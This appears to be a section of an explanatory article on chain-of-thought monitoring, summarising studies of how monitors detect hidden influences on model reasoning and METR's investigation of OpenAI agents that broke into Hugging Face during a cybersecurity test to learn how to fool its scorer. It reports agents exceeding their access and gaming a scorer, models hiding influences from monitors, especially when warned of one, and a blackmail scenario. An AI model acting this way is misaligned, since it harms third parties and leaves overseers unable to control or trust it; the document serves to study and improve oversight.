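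In the CV study, Qwen3-8B read identical CVs under names that suggested a Black woman or a White man. It almost never mentions such details in its reasoning, but differences in which considerations came up there accounted for, on average, 77.5% of the gap in its decisions between the two sets of names. This figure comes from a statistical model rather than from resampling, and the pattern was significant for only five of the eight CVs.

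### Detecting the influence from one run

A pair of runs can show that a detail changed the output. Two studies from August 2026 also used such pairs to grade monitors that saw only one run from each pair.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, on the same tasks with and without an irrelevant detail. One version of the prompt mentioned the detail in passing, while another told the model to act on it and hide having done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning from the run with the detail. The monitor was told which detail to look for, but not whether the model's behaviour had changed. The table shows how often it recognised the influence when the detail had affected the model.

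| Task | Example of a detail | Detected, passing remark | Detected, instruction to act on it and hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice, such as an airline | Critics object to one airline's labour practices | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, patients, job candidates or poems | The poet is vegan | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | The right answers to the examples all share a position | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% |
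| Choosing a software library | Concern about how a library treats its contributors | 93% | 94% |

Telling a model to hide something made it easier to catch in the first three tasks, because the instruction tended to appear in the model's reasoning. Duzan and Cooper Stickland conclude that most existing tests, which rely on such instructions, may make monitoring look more reliable than it is.

When a model was told to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing, it switched its everyday choices almost as often as before, but the monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%. A developer who tried to remove a bias with such an instruction, and checked the result by reading the model's reasoning, might think it had worked.

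Detection improved when the model had to reason in order to use the detail. Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced a simple fact about an airline with a chain of facts about its contractors, scattered through the prompt. On the everyday choices where such a replacement was possible, detection rose from 12% to 51%. Most models had to write the steps down once chains reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until chains reached fifteen. If this trend continues, stronger models will be able to use longer chains without mentioning them.

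These rates cover only the cases in which behaviour changed, so they don't measure false alarms. A second score multiplies the share of real influences the monitor caught by the share of other cases it correctly left unflagged. For passing remarks, this score was 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 on the four tasks, in table order. The monitor agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 120 cases, so its misses mostly reflect what the reasoning contained. For the Claude models, the monitor had only summaries of the reasoning, which are all Anthropic makes available.

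### When an influence leaves a trace

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) helps to explain why some influences are visible and others aren't. In its experiment, the user suggests an answer, and the model counts as relying on the suggestion if it gives that answer with the suggestion and a different one without it. The suggested answer is always correct, so the monitor has to work out whether the model would have given it anyway. If the suggestion were wrong, the answer alone would reveal the influence, because a model would seldom reach that answer by itself.

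A language model that read the reasoning scored an AUROC of about 0.88 on arithmetic and 0.67 on common-sense questions (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). In arithmetic, the answering model often calculated one number but gave the user's number as its answer. Its final answer contradicted its last step in 79% of the cases where it had relied on the suggestion, compared with 4% of the others. Common-sense questions allow many plausible arguments, so the answering model could usually write one that supported the suggested answer. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced that reasoning with reasoning from an unrelated question, the AUROC of a monitor trained for the task rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

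They also tested models that reason in internal numerical states and write out only the answer. On arithmetic, a probe of the model's internal activity scored about 0.9 whether or not there was written reasoning to read. The probe was less reliable on common-sense questions, where its score for one of these models fell to 0.53 on a new question set. All these results come from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Ferreira and colleagues had trained to rely on hints, so they are weak evidence of how often larger models rely on hints without such training.

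### Scoring a monitor when the cue helps only sometimes

With random outputs, a single pair of runs can't show whether a particular answer depended on the hint. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that needs only the success rates. Their cue is often the user's guess, which is again correct. They first work out the smallest share of correct answers that must be due to the cue:

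minimum share = (success rate with cue − success rate without) / success rate with cue

They then compare this with how often the monitor, on reading a correct answer, says that the model relied on the cue:

monitorability score = share of correct answers flagged / minimum share, up to a maximum of 1

If a model is right 40% of the time without the cue and 80% with it, at least half of its correct answers with the cue depend on it. A monitor that flags 30% of those correct answers scores 0.6 (30% divided by 50%), and one that flags half scores 1. A monitor that flags every answer, or the wrong half, also scores 1. The score can therefore show that a monitor flags too few answers, but not whether it flags the right ones.

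Wang and colleagues average the score over questions where the cue raised the success rate, but they estimate each rate from only four runs. If a model gets a question right half the time with or without the cue, the cue will appear to help in about 36% of such comparisons by chance. Their main comparison is less prone to this error because it includes a question only if the cue raised the success rate in three separate settings.

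The settings are different depths of a *looped* model, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each word. Some commentators have speculated that GPT-6 Astra has this design, which might explain why OpenAI found it less monitorable than its predecessor. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters that was told to hide the cue, going from four passes to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The engineering score fell less, and the other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. Looped models as a group were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth, so the design alone doesn't explain the change OpenAI reported.

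### From what changed the output to what it was for

As in the scheduling case, finding out what changed an output doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve. When the correct answers to the examples are all in the same position, models choose that position more often, but it is hard to think of what they would be trying to achieve by doing so. A monitor that treated every unmentioned influence as concealment would flag the model for hiding something it may never have represented as a reason.

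The effect of the professor's opinion is harder to interpret. The model might treat the opinion as evidence, aim to agree with the professor, or repeat any answer that the prompt mentions. All three would make the professor's answer more common, so the basic comparison can't distinguish them, but more specific changes to the prompt could.

| Added to the prompt | Treats the opinion as evidence | Wants to agree with the professor | Repeats whatever the prompt mentions |
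|---|---|---|---|
| The professor will never see the answer | Still follows it | Stops | Still follows it |
| The professor was guessing at random | Stops | Still follows it | Still follows it |

Only the first addition removes the effect that agreement could have on the professor. It is therefore the only one that bears directly on intent in the behavioural sense, and it does so only if the model understands what the added sentence implies.

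### METR's account of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they broke in mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

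Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, explains in a shorter post with the same title that the investigators took the agents' reasons for joining the attack from the agents' reasoning. The most common reason was to learn about the scorer. Other reasons were to find solutions to particular tasks and to get shared infrastructure or login details.

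So the attribution rests largely on what the agents wrote, which misleads if the motives they stated are justifications added afterwards. Their writing is probably better evidence here than in the blackmail scenario, because these agents planned for days and divided the work among hundreds of others. Macar and colleagues note that a model is more likely to need to state its goals when it reasons about something complex.

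The agents' behavior also supports METR's view. They had already worked out how to produce the codes that prove success in ExploitGym, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the codes the wrong way. (OpenAI had no such check.) Many were also convinced that their own task was impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal.

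The behaviour of one agent, which had assigned work to many others, came close to an altered run that occurred naturally. The agent hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to break into. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, and METR couldn't rule out that it had run out of budget.

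Nobody could test the attribution by rerunning the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and METR had no access to it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of this internal model. The obvious experiment would have been to tell the agents that no scorer would read their transcripts and see whether they still targeted Hugging Face. An OpenAI researcher suggested another possible reason they joined in, that training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some situations. The agreed scope excluded that explanation, as well as how the behaviour arose in training and what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

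METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. That could make that agent's stated reasons look more convincing than they should. METR says it can't rule out that the copies deliberately misled it, though it caught no instance of this.

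### Cost, rare behaviour and recognised tests

METR spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on reading alone. Repeating the episode would have meant running tens of thousands of agents, some for days, and giving them a safe copy of everything the original agents had interacted with. Running just one agent would not have been enough, because it would have found no messages from the others.

Resampling takes a lot of computation, even for one short report. If an agent's reasoning has 60 sentences, sampling 100 continuations from each takes 6,000 runs. Macar and colleagues regard the computation required as the main limitation of their method and think it suits later analysis better than real-time monitoring. An overseer could save the input to every run and resample only the runs that looked suspicious.

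Rare behaviour is harder to study. If an agent hides failures in one run out of a thousand, there is a 90% chance that a hundred new runs will contain no example, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3,000 runs. Showing that a change to the prompt halves the rate would take about 47,000 runs of each version. Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by starting new runs partway through ones that had ended in blackmail, where that outcome was much more common. Their results therefore describe what affected the outcome from that point on, but don't show how often the model gets that far.

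For the CV study, Macar and colleagues chose cases in which the model sometimes accepted the candidate and sometimes rejected them. If the model rejected a candidate every time, removing any one sentence would change nothing, so every sentence would appear unimportant.

A model may also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing or watching it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack shaped days of work around a scorer's check that didn't exist. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's coding task, the monitor caught every case in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction to act on a detail and hide its influence. The monitor caught none when the prompt also warned of a monitor and pressed the model harder to conceal the influence.

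In an altered run, a line such as "The overseer has already accepted your work" may make the agent suspect a test. To check for this, the overseer can add an equally odd sentence unrelated to acceptance, such as "The overseer has already had lunch", to a second set of runs. If the agent starts mentioning the failures just as often in those runs, the overseer can't attribute its original silence to wanting its work accepted. Resampling from a saved input avoids adding anything strange, although an agent that can check the date or contact outside services might still notice the replay.
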